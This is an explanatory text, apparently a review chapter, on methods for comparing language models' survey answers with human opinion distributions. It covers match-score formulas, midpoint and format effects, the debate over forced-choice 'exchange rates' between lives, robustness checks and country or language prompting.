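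Both numbers are valid. The higher one describes the model's opinions when it gives any, and the lower one describes what a user is likely to get. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the match score and reported refusal rates separately. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps "Refused" in the distribution for a measure that ignores the order of the options.

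Refusal rates taken from token probabilities need careful interpretation. In OpinionQA, 1.5% of people's answers were refusals, and two of OpenAI's tuned models came close, at about 2%. The base models put 13% to 21% of their probability on the refusal option. This probably doesn't reflect caution, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over five answer letters puts 20% on "Refused" whatever the question is.

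Dropping whole questions, as the Ghent study did with eight items, can also change how models compare. GPT-5.5 scored 0.607 across all the items it answered but 0.581 without those eight, while Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed. People also avoid some of these questions. For example, 14.9% of respondents did not place themselves on the left–right scale.

### Three ways to score the match

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting one step for each option an answer moves. For ordered options numbered 1 to $N$, let $F_M(k)$ and $F_H(k)$ be the shares of the model's and the people's answers at option $k$ or lower. Then

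$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_M(k) - F_H(k)|, \qquad \text{Score}_W = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

This measure gives a model credit for having the right spread of answers and for near misses. Like any numbered Likert scale, it needs options that are ordered and equally spaced. Santurkar and colleagues had to make an exception for answers such as "neither good nor bad" when the survey listed them last. With "very good" at 1 and "very bad" at 2, they placed "neither" at 1.5.

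Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $A = (P_M + P_H)/2$:

$$\text{Score}_{JS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_M(i)\log_2\frac{P_M(i)}{A(i)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_H(i)\log_2\frac{P_H(i)}{A(i)}}$$

The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score depends on how closely the shares match on each option and ignores how the options relate to each other. It therefore works for the gambling question, but it does not give partial credit for answers close to the right option.

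The Ghent study compares the model with individuals. If $a_p$ is person $p$'s answer, $a_M$ the model's most frequent answer and $R$ the number of options, the score for $n$ people is

$$\text{Score}_I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{|a_p - a_M|}{R}\right)$$

Scoring the model against each respondent favors a single answer that is close to most people's answers. Because every respondent gets a score, researchers can relate the match to age, income and religion together, which they can't do with a country's distribution of answers. But this method counts the model's answers as one answer, however varied they were.

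Suppose everyone in a survey chooses option 1 of 4. One model always chooses option 2 and another always chooses option 4.

| Measure | Model choosing 2 | Model choosing 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 0 |
| Individual distance | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The Jensen-Shannon score ignores the order of the options. On a four-option scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it treats mild agreement as no closer to strong agreement than strong disagreement is. The individual score never reaches 0 on this scale because it divides the distance by the number of options, 4, and the largest possible distance is 3. Scores from different measures should not be compared, and some researchers report several. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports the OpinionQA score and two measures that ignore order.

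The last step is to average the scores over questions, which loses information whichever scoring formula is used. If a model scores 0.95 on nine questions and 0.35 on one about abortion, its average is 0.89, which hides the low score on abortion. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees raise all the scores and shrink the differences between countries. In GlobalOpinionQA, many questions were asked in only some countries, so two countries' scores may be based on different questions.

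### The midpoint problem

Suppose 20% of people choose each option on a five-point scale. The table shows the scores for a model that always answers 3, one that always answers 1, and one that draws each answer at random from the true distribution.

| Model | Individual distance | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
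| Draws from the true distribution | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that always answers 3 is 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 steps away from the five groups of people, or 1.2 steps on average, so it scores $1 - 1.2/5 = 0.76$. A model that reproduces the population perfectly scores only $1 - 1.6/5 = 0.68$, because two answers drawn at random from this population are 1.6 steps apart on average. The Wasserstein measure reverses the ranking, giving $1 - 1.2/4 = 0.70$ to the model that always answers 3 and 1.00 to the one that reproduces the population.

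The same is true when opinion is unevenly spread, because a group's median always has the smallest average distance to its members' answers. Under the individual measure, then, no way of answering can score better than repeating the median. When opinion is divided, the median is often near the middle of the scale.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the Ghent paper, names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large in its main text as models that tend to choose the midpoint, but names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large in its appendix. These three models have the highest overall match scores of the ten, but the scores don't show that they represent Europeans best. To check the effect of answering style, Wightman and colleagues included an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. The differences between social groups did not follow its pattern overall, but this doesn't show that the ranking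 of models is reliable.

The Wasserstein measure penalises the habit more, though it still gives a score of 0.70 for saying nothing. In one example from *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10 on a ten-point question about religion, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5.

A flat distribution can also get a high score without matching anyone in particular. Grief-Albert and colleagues report Wasserstein distances for 59 four-option questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. When these distances are converted to the OpinionQA score, a model that gives each option 25% would get about 0.81. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a related effect when they ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched the stated distributions of OLMo 3.1, an open model. Mongolia came second, level with Western countries, although the model's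 training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolians' answers and the model's were spread nearly evenly over the options. A score is much easier to interpret next to the scores of a model that always picks the midpoint and one that spreads its answers evenly.

### Convergence on a global average

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare countries' average scores. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave ten models the 24 questions behind Hofstede's six dimensions. They told each model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries, and repeated this in 20 languages. Whatever the country, the models' results came out close together and near the middle of almost every dimension, while the real countries were much further apart. (The words "average person" may have encouraged this.)

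On raw distance, India was the best-matched country. Sukiennik and colleagues regard that as incidental, because India's real scores are close to the average of all 20 countries and the models gave roughly that average for everyone. They therefore propose a deviation ratio:

$$\text{Deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{country's distance from the 20-country average}}{\text{models' distance from the country}}$$

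Suppose one country is 5 points from the global average and the models miss it by 5, while another is 30 points away and the models miss it by 15. The first country has the smaller error, but its ratio of distance to error is 1, which a model could get by always giving the global average. The second country's ratio is 2, so the models must have learned something about that country.

The United States had by far the highest ratio, 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. India's ratio was 1.02. Fifteen of the 20 countries were below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. This suggests that for most countries, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. Models built in China also matched the United States better than they matched China.

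These models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Newer ones may have a milder form of the same tendency. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted the answers of groups within countries. For 14% to 20% of the real differences between a group and its country, they predicted exactly the national figure.

### What OpinionQA found

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to personal finances. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. They used the match score in three measures.

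Representativeness is the match between a model's default answers and those of the public or a group. Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to the general public's than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

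Human-feedback training changed both the level and order of the scores. The table compares davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, OpenAI's most recent tuned model in the study.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

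The tuned model was further from every group in the table, including the liberals and high earners it had moved towards in relative terms, because its answers lacked variety. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened each group's distribution until nearly everyone in it held the most common view. Text-davinci-003 was close to the sharpened versions of liberals and moderates, which means it exaggerated how much people in those groups agree. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so the effect depended on how each company tuned its model.

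Steerability is the match after the prompt tells the model which group to answer for. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on 500 contentious questions and kept the best result for each question, which somewhat inflates the scores. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the named groups, but the gaps between well-matched and poorly matched groups remained.

Consistency is the share of topics on which a model best matches the same group that it best matches overall. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. The later OpenAI models generally leaned liberal but were closer to conservatives on religion, so a single label such as "left-leaning" leaves out much of the variation across topics.

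Santurkar and colleagues call the dataset a probe, "not a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Their results give another reason for caution. The smallest model, ada, with 350 million parameters, scored highest for nearly every group, though it is unlikely to have had the best grasp of American opinion.

### What later work confirms and changes

The finding that tuning narrows a model's answers has held up well. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of three newer open-weight models on questions from one of the Pew polls that OpinionQA uses. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base version was closer to the public in every comparison. When the results are converted to the OpinionQA score, the base models average about 0.85 to 0.86 and the post-trained ones 0.77 to 0.81, which is no better than an even spread over the options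 would score.

Their study also limits the conclusions that OpinionQA can support. When they asked the models for percentages instead, the post-trained models were generally more accurate than the base models. Post-training had made the answers less varied without removing the information about what people think. The largest companies do not release base versions of their best models, so nobody outside those companies can check whether this is true of those models.

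Base models' good scores are also less impressive than they looked in 2023. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger base models often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, regardless of how Americans had answered. On Wasserstein distance, Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models beat an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons, but on a measure that ignores the order of the options, they did so in only 11 of 21. The base models' answers still contained some information about groups, since pairs of groups that disagreed more in reality also tended to be further apart in those answers.

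The evidence is more mixed on whether training on human feedback changes whose opinions a model matches. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of this training in Anthropic's model and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions it matched. They compared countries, whereas Santurkar and colleagues compared groups of Americans, so both results could be right. The Ghent study shows that current commercial models still tilt towards educated and well-off people in Europe. It replicated the result for age less clearly. The youngest and oldest respondents were both slightly further from the models on average, but the pattern varied by model.

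Models still give overconfident answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol eight policy questions from Korean national surveys, each with two positions to choose from. Given no information about who was answering, the model chose the same position every time or nearly every time on six of the eight questions, and the average gap from the Korean public was 41 percentage points. On climate technology it chose one position every time, while Koreans split 51 to 49. Jang and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which by itself pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time. But when the models answered as varied Korean citizens, all six in the study were still 23 to 31 points away from the public, and raising GPT-6-sol's temperature to 1 did not help.

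GPT-6-sol's best match was on housing, where it chose the first position 49% of the time and Koreans chose it 53% of the time. The prompts for that question differed only in the order of the two statements, which the researchers had randomised. The near-even split is therefore probably an effect of the order and is weak evidence of the model's view of housing.

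## Checking that the result does not depend on how the question is put

GPT-6-sol appeared evenly split on Korean housing policy, probably because its answer depended on the order of the two statements. Similar effects may influence any match score. Researchers check for them by asking a model the same questions again and changing only details that should not matter. They may reverse the options, ask for words instead of a number, lengthen the scale, add a neutral option, or ask for reasons. They then compare the shift in the answers with the real differences between countries. If reversing the options moves a model's answers by more than the typical gap between two countries, the model may appear closer to one of them only because of how the questionnaire was written.

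### Stability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind earlier work. Stability means that a model's closeness to a culture's views stays much the same when the evaluation changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. Extrapolability means that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably get a model to adopt a particular culture's views.

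The stability check put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Every question had four ordered options and complete data for the same 15 countries, including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The check included versions with the options in reverse order. For example, one question asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, with options running from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and the other way round in another. Separately, the check varied whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its text.

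Khan and colleagues converted every answer $r$ to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Each step on a four-point question is worth 1/3, or about 0.33. The study compared shifts in the models' answers with the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step. Suppose that reversing the options moves a model by one step in the same direction on 62 of the 180 questions and changes nothing else. Its average answer shifts by $62/180 \times 1/3$, or about 0.115, just above that standard deviation. All five models changed their answers significantly when only the presentation changed, and the shifts were frequently larger than 0.114.

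Two features of the test make the models look less stable than they might otherwise. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model's answer can switch completely when the underlying probability moves only from 51% to 49%. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that always taking the most probable token gives match estimates that differ significantly from those based on repeated sampling. The test also lacks a figure for how much people's answers shift when a pollster reverses the options. People are sensitive to such changes too, so a fair comparison would need that figure as well as the gap between countries.

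### Hidden preferences in cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models show when they are not asked about values. They started from 813 cover letters for technology jobs and had GPT-4o rewrite them to express opposite ends of each of Hofstede's six dimensions. An applicant with the same qualifications might sound individualist in one version and collectivist in the other. They asked the five models to rate 600 pairs, 100 for each dimension.

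They then changed the procedure in four ways. The models rated the two letters against each other or one at a time, used a scale of four, five or six points, took the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and either gave reasons or did not. The table shows the size of each effect, with an asterisk where $p < 0.01$. The columns for scale and role show the spread across three versions, and the other two show the difference between two, so the sizes are best compared within a column.

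| Dimension | Together or singly | Scale length | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

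Thirteen of the 24 effects pass that threshold. Power distance hardly moved under any of the changes, while long-term orientation moved a great deal when the models had to give reasons.

Some of these changes are not neutral. The hiring manager in the prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", a phrase missing from the other two roles. This phrase could easily make a letter about long-term plans more attractive, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. Asking for reasons also changes more than the format, because it gives the model more text to work from. The effects of scale length are smaller but harder to explain in these ways.

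The method used to measure values also affects the results. In their study of human rights, Samway and colleagues compared ratings from 1 to 5 with written paragraphs. Llama 3.3 gave noticeably different distributions in the two formats in every language, while Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 gave similar ones. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the two formats differed most in English. Samway and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues that compared three methods of probing values: reading the probabilities of answer tokens, measuring the probability the model assigns to a whole sentence, and letting the model write freely. Small changes to the input changed the results of all three, and the values they measured were only weakly related to the model's behaviour in concrete scenarios. No method can therefore serve as the standard for checking the others.

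### Extrapolability and steerability

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues used Hofstede's 24-question survey and 65 countries. They divided the countries at random among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each country assigned to it. An algorithm then grouped similar countries, first by all six cultural dimensions and then by every smaller set of them. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

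With only one or two dimensions, agreement with the full grouping was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 as the number of dimensions grew, although part of that rise is expected because a set of five dimensions shares most of its data with the set of six. The real data from people showed the same pattern, so the problem lies more with narrow questionnaires than with language models. A country's position on individualism alone is a poor guide to which countries resemble it overall, and researchers who find a model "close to Germany" on one dimension should claim only that.

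For steerability, they returned to the 180 survey questions and told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They tried a prompt from earlier research and then one that a program had optimised using half of the questions and the human answers to them. Each country's answers and each model's answers became a list of numbers, and the researchers compared the distances between lists:

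$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{average distance between a model and a country}}{\text{average distance between two countries}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the models were as close to the countries as the countries were to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country represent a population better than a model told to imitate it.

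The ratio of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the yardstick of 0.114. If 0.114 is the typical spread of countries' averages on a question, two countries differ by about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.114 = 0.16$. A ratio of 6.14 would then put the models 0.99 away from the countries on a scale of length 1. The models and the countries would have to answer at opposite ends of the scale almost every time, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. A ratio of 1.94 is much more plausible because it implies a distance of about 0.31, or roughly one step on a four-point scale.

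Some of that distance may also come from comparing single answers with averages. A country's average can fall between the options a model has to choose from, and a real person from Jordan would also be some way from the Jordanian average on most questions. The test is good evidence that these prompts did not make a model's single answers resemble a national average, but it does not show whether the models could have estimated the average if asked for percentages.

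### The dispute over forced choices and the value of lives

Khan and colleagues' last experiment responded to a widely discussed claim by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, that large language models have coherent value systems. Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which implied state of the world they preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

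$$\Phi\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an outcome's average utility, $v$ is its variance and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program answering at random.

To compare lives across countries, they used outcomes in which some number of people from a country are saved from terminal illness. For each country $X$ they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people:

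$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as one life from another. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's exchange rate is roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they describe such results as deeply ingrained biases.

Exchange rates can exaggerate a small preference. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. When $b_1 - b_2$ is 0.5, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.6 and a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 12. A rate of ten may therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that the number of lives has little effect on its choices.

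Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and the same 11 countries, asking for every pair, in both directions, whether it would be preferable to save the life of a person from one country or from the other. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50. They argue that the ranking resulted from how the question was asked and should not count as evidence of a stable bias in the model.

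Mazeika and colleagues do not cite this experiment in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, but they defend forced choices in its appendices. They argue that a model with no preference between two outcomes shows this by always picking the same letter. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in both orders. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

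This is a good answer to the objection that forcing a choice must create preferences the model doesn't have. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries and had only favoured a letter, averaging would have given the countries equal values. The values were unequal, and Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they removed the neutral option. The two groups agree that GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose, but they disagree about what that means.

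Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny ranking lives when someone asks it directly. They would expect a model that has learned to say all lives are equal, but still favors some over others, to choose "no preference" every time. A model that favors some lives so weakly that it does so only when no better answer is available would also choose "no preference". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also covered only GPT-4o and compared one life with one life, so it did not test exchange rates directly. The experiment does show that the forced choices are not GPT-4o's considered position, because the model never made them when it had an alternative.

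The original prompt asks which state of the world is preferable but leaves the model to assume the background. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation, giving the example of a model that assumes cancer has already been cured and so would assign little value to news of a cure. Their robustness checks varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the question after long programming tasks. The utilities remained highly correlated, but none of the checks added a neutral option. A high correlation across many outcomes can also hide changes in the small utility gaps between countries on which exchange rates depend.

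Testing whether the utilities predict anything else would give better evidence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to outcomes of the same kind, including 150 about lives saved in different countries, and then makes those outcomes depend on the model's success at an unrelated task. It reports a gap between the utilities and the model's behaviour, which is evidence against treating the utilities as goals.

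### What a neutral option does to other studies

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) ran a pilot in which models could choose a selfish, a generous or a balanced course of action. Every model chose the balanced one every time, so the main experiment offered only the other two. Its generosity scores therefore come from choices between two options that no model picked when a balanced one was available.

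Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, which is separate from the study of Asian opinion with the same title. They asked the models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

The researchers also ranked the same values by the models' choices in concrete dilemmas and compared this ranking with the one from the abstract values. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, probably because the neutral option removed preferences too weak to mean much. When models could stay neutral in both, many correlations fell to around zero or below because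 too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

Whether to offer a neutral option or force a choice depends on the purpose of the test. A neutral option shows how often a model states a preference when it doesn't have to, while a forced choice shows which way it leans when it must pick. A chatbot user can usually accept "it depends", but a program that sorts job applications may not allow that answer. Researchers can run both versions and report the share of neutral answers next to the ranking.

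### Findings that survive a change of format

Broad patterns often hold when a change of prompt alters the exact scores. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their OpinionQA analysis with reordered options and other prompt templates, and found the same overall trends. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares survey results with models' estimates of how appropriate people in different societies find certain behaviours. Its alternative prompts reworded the question and replaced a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 with one from 0 to 100, but every model still estimated less variation between societies than the survey had measured.

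*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* evaluates 12 models using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to ten value questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in the self-expressive half, which supports the usual finding of a Western lean. Their exact positions were much less certain. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved a small Qwen model by no more than 0.11.

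The paper also proposes a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The numerator adds the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated to the standard deviation across 30 rewordings. The denominator is the spread between the 12 models' average answers, although its label suggests the spread between countries. If a model's answers vary by 0.6 on repetition and 0.9 on rewording, and the models differ from each other by 1.2, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. This happened for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and the highest ratio was 5.56. Someone using this questionnaire could fairly say that models as a group lean towards self-expression, but often couldn't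 tell which of two models leans further.

### Cultural consensus theory

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) makes the most direct claim that wording matters less than culture. It uses cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed to find a group's shared answers without an answer key. The method assumes that people who know the shared answers tend to agree with each other, and estimates those answers from that agreement.

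The method starts with a table of respondents and their answers. It calculates how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate, and then finds the single pattern that best explains all these correlations. Respondents who fit the pattern closely get a high competence score $c_n$, which measures agreement with the group, not knowledge of the truth. The consensus answer to each question is an average weighted by competence:

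$$\tilde{y} = \frac{\sum_n c_n r_n}{\sum_n c_n}$$

Suppose three people answer 1, 1 and 4 on a four-point question, and their competence scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The consensus, weighted by competence, is $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/2.0 = 1.3$, which rounds to 1, while the ordinary average is 2. VE, the share of total variation that the main pattern explains, indicates how strong the consensus is.

Pothugunta and Lalor asked ten models to answer 146 World Values Survey questions as someone from each of ten countries would. They used six prompt templates, including a plain question, an instruction to think step by step, and a request to play a citizen. This gave them 60 sets of answers per country, which they compared with those of real respondents. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer equals the human one. The difference in variance is the models'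 agreement score (VE) minus the people's, so a positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do. On corruption, consistency was 0.80 in ethnically diverse countries and 0.88 in the others, but the difference in variance was positive in both, so the models usually gave the typical answer but overstated how widely people share it.

Pothugunta and Lalor ran the analysis separately for each template to check the effect of wording. Wording made a measurable difference, especially in the less diverse countries, but they said it "seem[ed] small" compared with the effect of cultural grouping.

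That comparison is weaker than it sounds. "Cultural grouping" here means a division into five countries with low ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with high diversity, such as Peru and the United States, so the comparison does not show whether wording matters less than the difference between Japan and Greece. Pothugunta and Lalor give no statistic for the comparison, and the effect of grouping is mostly uncertain. After they corrected for testing 12 topics, consensus consistency did not differ significantly between the groups on any topic at the usual 5% level, and variance differed significantly on only one. That topic, labelled happiness and well-being, covers how often families have gone without food, medicine or shelter, which is a matter of hardship more than values.

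The templates also differ only in wording. The order of the options and the length of the scale stay the same, and no template adds a neutral answer, so the study does not contradict Khan and colleagues. A model's answers may change little when the instruction is rephrased but still change a lot when the scale is reversed.

### Whether newer models are more stable

Some evidence suggests that models' preferences become more stable as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices when the order of the options changed. They were also less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The probability of such a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models.

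Even a large model's answers can depend on how a question is put. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, GPT-4o's noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 on six of ten questions. Across rewordings of a question on whether homosexuality is justifiable, answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in that study, had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. GPT-6-sol's answers on housing show that order effects can still decide a result in a much more recent model. Khan and colleagues found that changes in format can outweigh differences between countries. That effect may now be weaker, since none of these studies reran the full set of format changes on current leading models, so each new model needs to be checked separately.

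### A procedure for checking a result

The first step is to choose variants of the question that cover different kinds of change, since thirty paraphrases of one instruction will not reveal whether the order of the options matters. A basic design crosses two option orders, two ways of answering and the presence or absence of a neutral option, which makes eight versions. Adding several wordings brings the total to around thirty. Deliberate pressure from a user belongs in a separate test, because it is meant to change the answer.

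The number of variants needed depends on how rare a failure the researchers want to catch. If one format in ten would reverse a finding, and they pick formats at random, the chance of missing every such format is $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ with eight variants and $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$ with thirty. Each variant also needs enough repetitions to separate the format's effect from random variation in the model's answers.

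A claim that a model is closer to country A than to country B can be judged by the difference between the two match scores within each version of the question. A format that raises both scores equally does not change this difference. The table gives invented differences for the eight basic versions.

| Option order and form of answer | No neutral option | Neutral option |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending, number | 0.05 | 0.03 |
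| Ascending, words | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Descending, number | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Descending, words | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The average difference is 0.035, the standard deviation is 0.022 and the range is −0.01 to 0.06. A report should give all three, along with the number of variants that favour each country, here seven to one. It should also show how the difference changes with the type of variant. Here the average falls from 0.05 to 0.02 when the model can stay neutral, so much of the apparent closeness to country A depends on forcing a choice. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of variants would make the result look more precise than it is, because these eight variants are not a random sample of all possible ones.

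A cautious rule is to claim a difference only if it is more than twice the standard deviation across variants and has the same sign in nearly all of them. The invented difference fails because it does not exceed 0.044, twice the standard deviation of 0.022. If formats caused the same spread in the Ghent study, its gap of 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria would pass, but its gap of 0.01 between women and men would not. The researchers should also recalculate the difference on random resamples of the questions, because a result that depends on a few questions is no more reliable than one that depends on a format.

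*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* correlates scores across prompts, which is a useful addition. A high correlation supports the ranking of countries but does not show that the gaps between them stayed the same size.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister these evaluations, which means publishing the plan before collecting the answers. Two orders, two ways of answering, three scale lengths and the option of asking for reasons already allow 24 versions of one study. If no real difference existed and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. A researcher could try them all and publish only a significant one, and every number reported would still be accurate. The plan should therefore fix the questions, countries, model versions, prompt variants, scoring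 formula, treatment of refusals and size of difference that will count as a finding. Khan and colleagues also suggest red-teaming the evaluation, which here would mean asking someone outside the project to look, before publication, for a reasonable format that reverses the result.

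## Asking the model to answer for another country or in another language

Researchers name a country in the prompt or translate the question to test how well a model can represent people its default answers don't match. Either change might reasonably alter the model's answers, whereas reversing the order of the options should not. Durmus and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They asked one Anthropic model these questions under three conditions.

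In the default condition, the model answers the question as the pollster wrote it, which shows whose views its answers reflect when users reveal nothing about themselves. In the country condition, researchers also ask how someone from a named country would respond. This shows what the model associates with that country, but not the answers people there normally get. In the language condition, the prompt contains only the translated question. This comes closest to what a Turkish speaker, for example, gets from a chatbot, although a shift in the answers may come from the translation rather than from anything the model has learned about Turkey.

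Durmus and colleagues asked the model to answer for six countries and also questioned it in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

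The two methods could produce opposite answers. One question asked whether people should be able to call for violent protests in public. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said the government should be able to prevent such calls. The model chose that option when the prompt named Turkey. When the question was in Turkish, it chose the other option and called free expression a basic human right.

### A stereotype in place of a spread of views

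A model's answers can match a country's better on average and still be far off on particular questions. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time and said it depends on the situation 67.3% of the time. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable. When the prompt named Russia, the model called it unacceptable 73.9% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time, although "acceptable" was the most common answer among Russians, at 42.1%.

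The model's explanation for its answer referred to conservative views, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Its output reduced a divided population to a single type of Russian and showed a large, false difference between Russians and Americans on an answer that both gave equally often. Naming the country in the prompt did not clearly reduce the error. With or without the name, at least 40 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the Russian distribution.

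### How much naming a country helps

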